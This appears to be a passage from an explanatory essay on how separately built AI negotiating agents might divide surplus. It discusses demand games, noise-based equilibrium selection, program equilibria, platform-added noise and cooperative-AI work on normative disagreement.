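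Unjustified confidence can also cause more breakdowns. Suppose both agents' claims actually vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. If both agents are set to assume 0.01, the margin they leave would be too small about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent if both are set to assume 0.005. Frequent breakdowns would limit the race somewhat, but each developer would bear only part of the losses.

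### Commitment, waiting and readable code

A developer can commit more directly by building an agent that always claims 0.9. Once both developers have released their agents, neither agent can revise its policy during a deal, so choosing the policies is something like a demand game between the developers. Software could also wait for the other side's claim, and if it can, a single small uncertainty no longer favours a balanced division.

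If the agents exchange offers instead, their speed is a disadvantage. In Tsoy's model of alternating offers, the price stays close to the equal split only if the players' uncertainty about each other is small compared with what they lose by waiting one more round. If delay reduces payoffs by 10 per cent a year and the agents make one offer a week, the price is sure to be within 0.01 of the equal split when they know each other's values to within about 0.00002. With one offer a second, they would have to know them to within about 3 parts in 100 billion. A platform could fix this by limiting how often its agents may make offers.

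Agents that can read each other's code come closer to common knowledge than people can. Ann's program could claim 0.7 if Leo's program exactly matches a specified one, and claim everything otherwise. Leo's program could do the same with a claim of 0.3. A developer who changed their program would get nothing, so neither would change it. Computer scientists call this a program equilibrium, and Sinishaw and colleagues mention it as one way agents could coordinate without communicating.

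The same construction supports any division. It also prevents errors in the claims from selecting among the divisions. In Carlsson's model, if the leftover is split equally, Leo would want to ask for more than 0.3 because he has less to lose from a breakdown than Ann. Here he would certainly be punished for it. Readable code can therefore make an agreement very secure without determining what the agreement will be.

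Disclosing information has a similar effect. If the two agents can prove to each other what their estimates of a court order are, they no longer have the private errors that elimination depends on. They may know more about the payoffs but be no closer to knowing which division to expect.

### Adding noise on purpose

Natural noise may not have the right form, so a platform could add noise that does. It could act as the error-prone intermediary in Van Essen's model, publishing the size of the errors and drawing new ones at random for each deal.

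The errors in the bid and the ask must have the same distribution, but they can't be a single shared draw. If the intermediary draws one error and adds it to both, the gap between the bid and the ask doesn't change, so the deal goes through whenever the original bid is at least as high as the original ask. The line between agreement and breakdown is as sharp as before, and every division remains an equilibrium. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the noise in the gap is a tenth of what it would be with independent errors.

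The platform would have to keep the random draws secret until both agents had submitted their prices, because an agent that could predict the draws would know exactly how much it could claim. The platform would also have to stop the agents from trying again after a failed deal, because the theorem covers a single attempt. These requirements are easier to enforce on software than on people, who can contact each other afterwards.

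Larger errors make more deals fail and leave more of the surplus with the intermediary, while smaller errors weaken each agent's reason to move away from an unequal division that both expect. AI agents could respond to such small incentives, but the wide range of claims in Affonso's experiment suggests that current language models don't calculate that precisely unless trained to. No published experiment seems to have had language models play a demand game with errors added to the claims.

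### Relying on noise or agreeing on a rule

Researchers on cooperative AI, who study how AI systems can reach mutually beneficial outcomes, have mostly looked for an explicit way to choose among equilibria. Jesse Clifton raised the problem in a 2020 research agenda on conflict and cooperation between AI systems. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which Clifton co-wrote, considers developers who train their agents separately and release them without coordinating. Even if each agent follows a reasonable principle for sharing gains, negotiations can fail because the principles differ.

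In one of their examples, two players must choose the same option. The first option pays one player 4 and the other 1, the second pays each player 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. The first has the larger total, and the second gives the worse-off player more. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of average payoffs, would have the players toss a shared coin to choose between the two. An agent built to maximise the total and one built to protect the worse-off player would choose different options, and both would get nothing.

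Risk dominance doesn't select between the two equilibria either, because the product of the losses from deviating is 4 in both. Small errors about the payoffs would select whichever option the payoffs happened to favor.

Stastny and colleagues propose agents that can follow more than one principle and look for one that both sides accept. In their experiments, such agents cooperated significantly more often than agents with a fixed principle. But flexible agents can be exploited. If Ann's agent will accept either option and Leo's accepts only the one he prefers, Leo always gets the option he prefers, so every developer has a reason to build a stubborn agent. Two stubborn agents fail to agree. The researchers regard this trade-off between cooperating and avoiding exploitation as fundamental, and it resembles the race to make agents more certain.

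Agents may disagree about which beliefs are reasonable, as well as about what is fair. Such disagreement could undermine selection by noise, because elimination in a global game starts from a shared view of how the states and errors are distributed. If two developers built different assumptions about those distributions into their agents, each could follow the theory correctly and the agents could still make incompatible claims.

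Noise still has some advantages. Developers who have never met don't need to agree on what is fair, and the exact shape of the errors doesn't matter in Carlsson's model. A noisy intermediary doesn't need to know anyone's fallback, and if the agents know each other's, their own incentives lead them to the Nash solution.

An explicit rule, such as having a platform compute and impose the Nash solution, avoids the failed deals and the intermediary's cut. It also works with any number of possible claims and doesn't depend on the agents' beliefs about each other. But Ann can raise her share by exaggerating her fallback, so the platform would need evidence for each report. The developers would also have to agree on the rule. If Ann has the better fallback, her developer would prefer the Nash solution and Leo's would prefer equal shares.

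Agreeing on a rule for thousands of deals may be easier than agreeing on one deal. A developer whose agents act for buyers as often as for sellers gains little from a rule that favours either side, much as the Michigan students accepted unequal outcomes when they took turns in both roles. Agreeing on a rule is harder for a developer whose clients are nearly all in strong positions.

Developers can't avoid this negotiation by adding noise on purpose, because they must still agree to use the same platform, and the platform's rule for any leftover surplus sets the bargaining weights. Developers who can agree on that platform could usually agree on a formula for the split. The noisy platform is the better choice mainly when the agents know each other's fallbacks but can't prove them to anyone else.
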